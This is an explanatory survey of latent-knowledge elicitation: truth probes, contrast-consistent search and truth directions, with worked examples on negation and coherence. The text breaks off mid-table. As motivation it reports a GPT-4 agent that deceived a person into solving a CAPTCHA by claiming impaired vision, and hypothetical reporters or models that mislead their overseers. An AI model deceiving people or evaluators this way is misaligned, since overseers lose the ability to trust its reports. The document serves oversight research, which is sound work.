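# Can latent-knowledge elicitation rely on language models representing logical structure systematically?

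## Latent knowledge, probes and what it means to represent logic systematically

Latent knowledge is information that a language model represents internally, whether or not its answers express it. Eliciting latent knowledge means reading that information from the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, without trusting what the model writes. Several methods make assumptions about how models represent logic. Some assume that a model marks true sentences in the same way whatever their form, so that a detector built on sentences like "Paris is in France" also works on "Paris is not in Japan". Others search for any internal quantity that changes as truth should when "not" is added to a sentence. The evidence is mixed on whether language models represent logical structure regularly enough to support either approach.

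### Why answers are not enough

Asking a language model a question may not reveal what it knows, because developers first train it to predict text and then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly, and neither stage rewards truth as such. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites assistants that output more falsehoods when the prompt describes the user as poorly educated. It also cites an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. The agent's private notes from the same episode included the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot".

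*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its standard example, an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault to protect a diamond, and it chooses actions using a predictor, a model that forecasts what the security camera will show. Under some plans, the video would show a diamond that is no longer in the room, for instance because a thief has tampered with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The owners therefore train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence, and two different kinds of reporter give identical answers on those cases. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the room into human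 terms, while a human simulator outputs what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners need an honest report. Both fit the training data equally well, so the data cannot determine which one training will produce, and if the labellers ever make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator because it reproduces them.

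The vault is hypothetical, but researchers can already measure a gap between what models encode and what they output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of answer pairs, one correct and one incorrect, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. An external score used only the model's word probabilities, while an internal score came from a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. Measured knowledge was higher with the internal score in all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced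 it in 1,000 attempts. None of this involved deceit, and the classifier had labelled questions to learn from. Elicitation is harder when nobody has reliable labels.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which recurs in these experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Experimenters usually take the activation at the last token, often the full stop, because information flows only forward through the sentence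 and the last token can draw on everything before it.

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes such an activation and outputs a verdict, true or false. It has no access to the sentence itself. Most of the probes in this literature are linear, and the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use is typical. They subtract the average training activation from each activation, call the result *h*, and compute

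p(true) = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled sentences sets the weights *w*, which are the truth direction at that layer. The further an activation lies along this direction, the closer the output is to 1. The probe divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary.

Experimenters prefer such a simple classifier because a powerful one might work out the truth itself by combining information that the model never combined. They usually measure a probe's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one, so reversing its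 ranking would make it perfect.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes create the structure they find. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animal classes. The probes' AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the real weights, so the structure came from pretraining.

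Researchers also use AUROC to test transfer, by training a probe on one kind of sentence and scoring it on another. Bao and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as successful transfer. This is a lenient threshold, since a probe at 0.55 beats chance but is almost useless for judging a particular sentence. AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks true sentences above false ones. A probe could therefore score 1 on negated sentences while labelling every one of them "false", if its cut-off were in the wrong place.

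### Systematicity and its three strengths

The word "systematic" has a technical sense here, which comes from an argument against neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that the ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to understand certain others. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might understand one and not the other, because each entry can be learnt separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the two thoughts have the same parts, and that each part contributes approximately the same meaning wherever it occurs, a principle known as compositionality. They extended the point to inference, arguing that a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer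 P from "P and Q". They argued that neural networks don't guarantee such connections, because a network can learn one of these abilities without the other.

Queloz (2025) argues in *Explainability Through Systematicity* that this challenge has since lost much of its force, partly because researchers have found ways to train networks that recombine familiar parts and partly because language models have improved. Queloz distinguishes this narrow sense of systematicity from an older and more demanding one, in which a whole body of thought is consistent and coherent. Elicitation needs some of both, because "not" must have the same effect from one sentence to the next, and the verdicts on different sentences must be consistent with one another. It also needs a probe to be able to find the result, which neither sense guarantees. A model may answer questions about negated sentences perfectly and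 still hold the relevant information in a form that no single linear probe can read.

For truth in particular, three strengths of systematicity are worth keeping apart:

- Truth is **decodable** within a sentence form if some probe trained on sentences of that form separates the true ones from the false ones.
- Truth is **shared** across forms if one probe, with one set of weights, does this for several forms, such as affirmative and negated sentences.
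- Truth is **compositional** if the truth value the model represents for a compound sentence follows from the values it represents for the parts.

A probe can decode truth from a model that does not represent logic systematically. The model could separate true from false affirmative sentences along one direction and true from false negated sentences along another, so that each form had a good probe but neither probe worked on the other form. A method that trains on simple sentences and then judges complicated ones needs both kinds to share a direction. Even a shared direction could reflect memorized sentences, though. A model might have learned from its training text that Paris is not in Japan, and might mark that sentence as true along the shared direction, without ever using what it represents about "Paris is in Japan". High AUROC on both forms would not rule this out. An experimenter would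 have to change what the model represents about the simple sentence and see whether the value of the negated one changed with it.

### Four sentences about Paris

A small example shows why negation causes problems for linear probes. Each sentence has two codes, association and polarity. Association is +1 if the places named in the sentence belong together, as Paris and France do, and −1 if they do not. Polarity is +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not".

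| Sentence | Association | Polarity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 (true) |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 (false) |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 (false) |
| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | −1 | +1 (true) |

In every row, truth is the product of the other two codes. Plotted with association on one axis and polarity on the other, the sentences form the corners of a square, with the two true sentences at opposite corners and the two false ones at the remaining corners. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or". No straight line separates the true sentences from the false ones. To prove this, suppose that some weights *u* and *v* and a constant *c* made *u* × association + *v* × polarity + *c* positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. For the two true sentences, this means *u* + *v* + *c* > 0 and −*u* − *v* + *c* > 0, which add up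 to 2*c* > 0. For the two false sentences, it means −*u* + *v* + *c* < 0 and *u* − *v* + *c* < 0, which add up to 2*c* < 0. Since *c* cannot be both positive and negative, no such line exists.

A linear probe can therefore read truth across both polarities only if the model has computed the product and stored it along another direction. With truth as a third coordinate, the four points no longer lie in one plane, and a flat boundary at zero on the new axis separates the true ones from the false ones. A model may not do this at every layer or for every kind of sentence.

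If the model has not done so, a probe that reads only association will look flawless when trained on affirmative sentences, where association matches truth, but will get negated sentences backwards because negation reverses that match. Marks and Tegmark proposed "close association" as a feature of this kind, and text probabilities give a rough idea of how strong the association is. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most probable country. Across their sentences about cities, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigned to it was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

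Poulis and colleagues found the backwards pattern almost exactly inside a model. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from layer 4 onwards these were nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions. This suggests that the probes had picked up something like association, whereas a score of 0.5 would have suggested that they had picked up nothing relevant to negated sentences. The inversion was gone by the middle layers, where the probes transferred well.

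### What coherence demands

A set of probabilities is coherent if it agrees with the laws of logic and probability. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of six researchers, gives a convenient test: there must be some way of spreading probability over the possible states of the world that yields the right figure for every sentence at once. For negation this fixes the answer exactly:

P(not A) = 1 − P(A).

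A probe that assigns 0.7 to "Paris is in France" has to assign 0.3 to "Paris is not in France". The association-reading probe fails this requirement badly, because if it assigns 0.95 to the first sentence, it also assigns about 0.95 to the second, and the two add up to about 1.9 instead of 1.

Conjunction is looser. Let P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, and picture 100 equally likely situations, with A true in 70 of them and B true in 60. Both can be true together in at most 60, which happens if A holds wherever B does. At the other extreme they overlap as little as possible, but 70 and 60 make 130, so at least 30 of the 100 situations must contain both. The probability of "A and B" may thus lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. In general,

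max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The value is 0.42 if A and B are independent, but coherence does not require independence. The interval closes to a single point when the model is certain whether each part is true or false, because the parts' truth values determine the conjunction's. When the model is uncertain, the probability of a negation still follows from the probability of the statement it negates, but the probability of a conjunction also depends on how its two parts are related. A coherence check on a probe can therefore test negations against an exact value, but conjunctions only against a range.

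Coherence also requires giving the same probability to different wordings of the same claim. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same probability as the sentence with its halves swapped. They also explain that coherence appeals to people who want to elicit knowledge because it can be checked without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" must still sum to one. The same holds for the questions about the vault that no human labeller can answer.

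Researchers disagree about how much elicitation can rely on this, and there are four main views. The first is that logical consistency can reveal what a model knows. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is based on this idea, and trains a probe without labels by requiring the probabilities of two opposite answers to sum to one. Second, Marks and Tegmark, and also Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler in *Truth is Universal* (2024), hold that truth has its own direction in activation space, which works across logical forms. Third, Levinstein and Herrmann concluded, before they proposed their standards for belief, that a probe that fails on negated sentences has not found the model's beliefs. The fourth view, which Levinstein and Herrmann share with Farquhar and colleagues, is that consistency is too weak to identify knowledge, because many properties other than truth obey the same rules.

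## The view that logical consistency can reveal what a model knows

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the idea that the laws of logic could replace labels. They argued that truth has a structure that few other features of a text share. If "Yes" is the true answer to a question, then "No" is false, and vice versa, while the question's topic and difficulty stay the same whichever answer follows. Someone who doesn't know the right answers can therefore search a model's activations for a quantity that takes opposite values on opposite answers, and it has a good chance of being truth. The search uses neither human judgements nor the model's own answers, so it doesn't inherit errors from either.

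Hänni compares this search to Ramsification, a technique from philosophy that defines an unfamiliar term by its role in a theory. If a theory contains "Electrons have charge" and "Electrons cause lightning", then "electron" means whatever makes as many of the theory's sentences true as possible. But some contrived meaning will usually fit just as well as the intended one. Using a language model narrows the choice because the search can be limited to what the model represents. A model that predicts text well has probably learned useful concepts, and truth is plausibly one of them because, as Burns and colleagues point out, it helps with many tasks.

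### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with a set of yes-or-no questions without answers. For each question, the experimenter writes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but CCS receives no information about which. The answers can be any two labels that exclude each other, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The language model processes each text separately, and the experimenter records the activation at the last token.

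The two activations differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other is false. The difference in wording is the same for every question, so a probe can easily find it by mistake. CCS removes this difference by normalising the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, subtracting each group's average from every activation in that group.

A linear probe then converts each normalised activation *h* into a probability, σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), much as a supervised truth probe does. Let p(Yes) be the probability that the text ending in "Yes" is true, and p(No) the probability that the text ending in "No" is true. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

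consistency loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]²

confidence loss = [min(p(Yes), p(No))]²

Suppose the probe gives p(Yes) = 0.9 and p(No) = 0.2. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller of the two is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Both p(Yes) and 1 − p(No) estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", so CCS averages them to get ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. It answers "Yes" because this is above 0.5.

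Both losses are necessary, as a few other pairs of values show:

| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has zero consistency loss, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, but it doesn't distinguish between any texts. The confidence loss penalizes this probe. On its own, the confidence loss would allow a probe that outputs 0 for everything, which the consistency loss penalizes. If a probe gives the same value *p* to both halves of every pair, its loss is *p*² + (2*p* − 1)². *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* notes that this is lowest at *p* = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. To get below 0.2, a probe has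 to give the two halves different values.

This is an advantage over a supervised probe trained only on affirmative sentences, which can succeed by reading association. "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No" name the same places, so a probe that read only association would give both the same value, and its loss could never fall below 0.2. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) make a related point about the final answer in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. The average of p(Yes) and 1 − p(No) exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(Yes) is larger than p(No), which happens when *w* · (*h*(Yes) − *h*(No)) is positive, so anything the two activations share cancels out.

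CCS can therefore also answer correctly when its probabilities are far from sensible. Fry and colleagues compared the encoder of the model UnifiedQA, which reads the question, with its decoder, which produces the answer. On one dataset the probe's outputs looked much more confident on the encoder, yet its accuracy was 52% there and 98% on the decoder. They recommend not reading the outputs as probabilities. The 0.85 in the example is therefore better understood as a score than as the model's degree of belief.

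A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 to a pair has the same losses as one that gives 0.1 and 0.9, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings against the correct answers and reported the better result. This uses a small amount of label information and means that no probe can score below 50%.

### The original results

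Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying the topic of news articles, choosing the more plausible ending of a story, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and balanced them so that each answer was right half the time. They trained the probes without labels on 60% of the examples, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over about nine phrasings of each task.

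The main comparison was with zero-shot answers, where the model sees no worked examples and its answer is the label it gives the higher probability. Models often favour one label regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also calibrated these answers by moving the cut-off until half fell on each side. They used a supervised probe, trained with the correct labels, as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

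| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than the calibrated answers, which closed about a quarter of the gap between those answers and the supervised probe. Most of the gain came from T5 and GPT-J. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the phrasing of the task, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

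Two further results suggest that the probes did more than reproduce the model's answers or learn quirks of one dataset. Probes trained on one dataset usually worked on the others, even where the labels were different words. Those trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly higher than when each dataset had its own probe. Burns and colleagues also tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They gave it reviews with the sentiment label in the middle of the text, so its output at the last token should reveal little about sentiment. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy using the activations at that token, compared with 71.6% for the outputs.

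The experiment with misleading prompts is the most relevant to elicitation. Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before each task, stating for example that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected the model to imitate the pattern and answer wrongly even if it represented the right answer. UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The knowledge still seemed to be present in the model even though its answers got worse.

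This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The prefix had little effect on the other five models' answers, so they barely tested whether CCS could withstand it. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have confused UnifiedQA without prompting it to answer falsely. CCS held up on the encoder, but on the decoder, which is closer to the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, roughly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers.

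### How much of the success comes from the consistency law

CCS scores look less impressive next to those of a probe with random weights. Such a probe can score above 50% because the scoring method keeps the better of the two labellings, and because truth affects many directions in activation space. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Across the five datasets and four sets of activations that Fry and colleagues used, random probes averaged 64%, CCS 71% and supervised probes 87%. In reply to the re-tests, Collin Burns said that CCS raised accuracy from 75% to 95% on the easiest datasets, which still means a fifth as many errors.

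The consistency loss is also replaceable. Burns and colleagues tried principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the differences between the two halves of each pair, without a loss term for consistency or confidence, and got 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Fry and colleagues concluded that CCS succeeds because of the paired data, not the particular loss.

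Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the confidence and consistency losses separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which full CCS scores between 87% and 100%. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, but only 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. They explain that consistency is easy to achieve along any direction in which the activations hardly vary, since every text there gets a value near 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and truth is one of the main things that vary in a well-made set of contrast pairs.

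These findings weaken the claim that the consistency loss finds truth, but they don't remove logic from the method. A contrast pair already contains the law of negation, because the experimenter builds it so that exactly one half is true. Principal component analysis uses this as well. If A and B are the scores of the two halves along some direction, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

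The right-hand side is large when the scores within each half are widely spread, which resembles confidence, and when one score rises as the other falls, which resembles consistency. The law of negation therefore contributes mainly through the choice of texts, so the method depends on pairs whose halves differ in truth and little else. Schouten and Bloem found that COPA, a dataset that asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, breaks this condition. CCS averaged 59% on it. The two candidate answers often differ in pleasantness, and the strongest contrasting direction in the model tracked that difference. The second strongest direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

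### Why it might work on models that know more than people

The larger hope is that CCS will work on questions that people cannot answer, where human ratings are least reliable and a model might even learn to deceive its evaluators. Burns and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying to other players. The agent's messages would be unreliable, but it might still represent internally whether they are true. CCS needs no human labels, so it would not automatically fail where human judgement does, and an experimenter can train it on questions that nobody can answer.

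A probe might still find what a person would say instead of what the model has worked out, like the human simulator in the vault example. Burns has suggested that hard questions could separate the two. When people have no idea of the answer, a representation of human opinion should give about 0.5 to each half of the pair, for a loss of 0.25, while a model that knows the answer should have a representation with a loss near zero. This doesn't work when people are confidently wrong. Someone watching the doctored video of the vault would be sure that the diamond was there, so a representation of that person's opinion would satisfy both losses perfectly.

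Burns also expected models to contain only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information would be enough to choose between them. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* re-tested CCS and found evidence against this. It ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and accuracy had dropped only slightly after 20 rounds. Burns replied that the 20 directions might classify statements the same way, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter. Farquhar and colleagues have since proved that features unrelated to knowledge can also satisfy the CCS loss.

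The original experiments could not show whether the hope is justified, because people know the answers to the questions in all ten datasets and none of the six models was trying to deceive anyone. Burns later worked on a different approach, which looks for coherence among a model's answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that it judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77% accuracy, compared with 67% for CCS.

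### The logical assumptions CCS makes

CCS uses much less logic than its name might suggest. It assumes the following:

- Exactly one of the two answers to each question is true.
- The model represents the two halves of a pair as having opposite truth values.
- One direction in activation space marks truth in both halves, so that a single set of weights works for texts ending in "Yes" and for texts ending in "No".
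- Every statement is either true or false, and the model represents which with near certainty.

The last assumption comes from the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues interpret as the law of excluded middle. The loss requires more than that law, because a model that gives 70% to "Yes" and 30% to "No" is coherent but still incurs a loss of 0.09. Training therefore favours probes that give extreme scores, even on questions with no definite answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 70B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. CCS and the other methods they tried, whether unsupervised or trained on easier questions, spread their scores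 about as widely on both.

None of the listed assumptions requires the model to understand "not" inside a sentence. In the usual contrast pair, the halves differ only in a final label, and the model has to represent whether that label is right for the question. With labels such as "positive" and "negative", or "choice 1" and "choice 2", the pair contains no negation. A model could meet every assumption and still mishandle "Paris is not in Japan". Schouten and Bloem also describe pairs such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", and CCS needs the model to handle "not" correctly only if the experimenter uses pairs of this second type. A model that handles "not" well may also fail to meet the assumptions, because it may not evaluate every text it reads. Burns and colleagues list as a limitation that the model must be able to judge whether the input is true and must actually do so while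 processing it.

Normalisation adds the assumption that "Yes" and "No" are each right about half the time. Suppose that true texts lie at +1 along the truth direction and false texts at −1. If "Yes" is always right, every "Yes" text lies at +1, and subtracting their average moves them all to zero. The same happens to the "No" texts, so normalisation removes all the information about truth along that direction. If "Yes" is right nine times in ten, the distance between the two texts in a typical pair shrinks from 2 to 0.4. In the experiments in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, accuracy on film reviews fell considerably once the split reached 20 to 80. Canavan and colleagues found a less regular pattern on mathematics problems. As expected, CCS did worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all of them were wrong it did at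 least as well as on balanced data. Balance matters because the questions that people most want to ask, such as whether a plan is dangerous, may have the same answer almost every time.

CCS does not use conjunction, disjunction or entailment. Burns and colleagues mention conjunction only in an appendix, as a way to identify which of the two groups of statements is true. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the group it falls into must be the false one. Negation cannot identify the true group, because a statement and its negation would still have opposite truth values if "true" and "false" were swapped everywhere, whereas the same swap would turn "and" into "or". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions in this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

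Hänni's team proposed going further, with a "complete edition" of the method that would add a loss for every rule of inference. For the rule that P and "if P then Q" together imply Q, the probe would have to satisfy

min(t(P), t(if P then Q), 1 − t(Q)) = 0,

where t is the value it gives to a sentence. The equation excludes the case in which P and the conditional are both true while Q is false. The team had not run any experiments on this when they published the proposal, and they warned that English is ambiguous here, since "if P then Q" can be hard to distinguish from a claim made on the supposition that P. They suggested starting with a narrow set of sentences, such as statements joined by "and" or "or" about the heights of famous buildings.

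## The view that truth has a direction that holds across logical forms

CCS assumes that one direction marks truth in both halves of a contrast pair. The second view similarly holds that sentences of different logical form share a truth direction in the model, with true sentences lying further along it than false ones whether or not they contain "not". If so, people could train a probe on simple sentences they have labelled and apply it to sentences they cannot judge themselves. Marks and Tegmark gathered much of the early evidence for this view. *Truth is Universal* then explained why many truth probes fail on negated sentences even though a shared direction exists.

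### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

Marks and Tegmark studied the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted statements simple enough that the models would almost certainly know which were true. They also wanted the topics and sentence structures to differ so much between datasets that a probe could not carry over from one to another by recognising a topic or a phrase. Six of their datasets each follow a single template:

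| Statements | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine | 1,496 |
| Cities, negated | The city of Paris is not in Japan | 1,496 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine" | 354 |
| Spanish words, negated | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" | 354 |
| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one | 1,980 |

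Marks and Tegmark also joined city statements with "and" and "or", and took three messier datasets from earlier work. A final dataset contains no factual claims. It consists of passages of ordinary text generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on these passages learns to recognise probable text, which makes it a useful comparison because true sentences are often probable too.

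To find where a model might represent whether a statement is true, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacing activations at the city's name had a large effect, presumably because they encode which city it is. So did replacing those just before the answer, which already encode the word the model is about to output. The remaining effect came from activations at the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model has processed the whole claim but not yet begun to answer. They trained their probes on activations from there.

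Plots of these activations showed true and false statements separating clearly in the two larger models, but not always along the same direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, true "larger than" statements lay on the opposite side from true "smaller than" statements. A feature such as "the first number is the bigger one" would produce this pattern, since it holds for true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that models represent more abstract features as they get larger.

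### The difference-in-means probe

Their preferred probe requires no training procedure. Its direction is

θ = (average activation of the true statements) − (average activation of the false statements),

and its score for a new statement is θ · *h*, where *h* is the statement's activation after subtracting the overall average. Marks and Tegmark call it a mass-mean probe.

Logistic regression, the usual method, can find a different direction. Suppose a model also represents how large a city is, along a direction that is not perpendicular to truth. A city's size then shifts statements slightly along the truth direction, and logistic regression tilts its probe to compensate. The tilted probe may classify very well, but it no longer points in the direction along which truth changes the activations. The difference in means avoids this as long as large cities are equally common in true and false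 statements, because size then shifts both averages equally.

Probes transferred well between unrelated topics in the 13B and 70B models. After training on the two sets of number comparisons, every type of probe classified the statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common except that some of the statements are true, so the probes had probably found something general.

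That general feature was not simply the probability of the text. Truth and the probability assigned by LLaMA-2-70B have a correlation of 0.95 for the affirmative Spanish statements and −0.89 for the negated versions. Probes trained on probable text did well on the affirmative statements but worse than chance on datasets like the negated one, where true statements tend to be improbable.

Adding opposite statements to the training data also helped. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated city statements had higher average accuracy on other datasets than probes trained only on affirmative ones. Most of the gain was on the negated Spanish statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither kind contains "not" and both look very different from most of the test sentences. Marks and Tegmark attribute these gains to the fact that a feature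 such as close association matches truth in one half of the combined data and contradicts it in the other, so a probe can no longer rely on it.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

A probe can detect a feature that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the feature their probe had found, Marks and Tegmark changed activations along the probe's direction, θ, and checked whether the model's answers changed. They scaled θ so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe score as the average activation for true statements. The model read two labelled statements about Spanish translations and a third without a label, which it had to continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added θ to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false and subtracted θ if it was true.

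They measured the effect on *D*, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements,

effect = (*D* for altered false statements − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

Suppose *D* averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding θ raises the false average to 0.59. The effect is the rise divided by the original gap, 1.19 / 1.4 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the answers did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The calculation for true statements is the same with the roles of true and false reversed. The table shows the main results.

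| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
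| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities changed which statements about Spanish vocabulary the model labeled true, which is strong evidence that the model uses that direction. In the 13B model, the direction found by difference in means had a much larger effect than the one found by logistic regression, though both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe has found the direction the model uses.

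The experiment is less informative about whether this direction represents truth. All the altered statements were affirmative, and truth and association coincide for affirmative statements, so shifting activations along an association direction could have changed the answers in the same way. The direction for probable text also had a sizeable effect, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. Adding the negated cities, which should remove association from the probe, strengthened the difference-in-means results, which is some evidence that the direction represents truth. But adding "smaller than" to "larger than" weakened those results in the 13B model, where the effect for turning false statements into true ones fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

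### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark had found that training on opposites helps, and *Truth is Universal* gave this a precise geometric form. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler used statements on six topics, which Bao and colleagues list as animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish translations and general facts. Each topic has an affirmative set and a negated set. In their model, the activation at the end of a statement is approximately

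activation = topic mean + truth × *g* + truth × polarity × *p*.

Truth and polarity take the values +1 and −1, as in the earlier example about Paris. The vectors *g* and *p* (t_G and t_P in the paper) are the same for all topics. The general direction *g* separates true from false statements the same way for both polarities, while the separation along *p* reverses when the polarity changes. The topic mean is the average activation for statements of one topic and one polarity, so it includes any effect that the topic and the word "not" have on their own. Bürger and colleagues choose *g* and *p* to fit the activations as closely as possible.

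Applied to the four sentences about Paris, the model gives these positions relative to the topic mean:

| Sentence | Truth | Truth × polarity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
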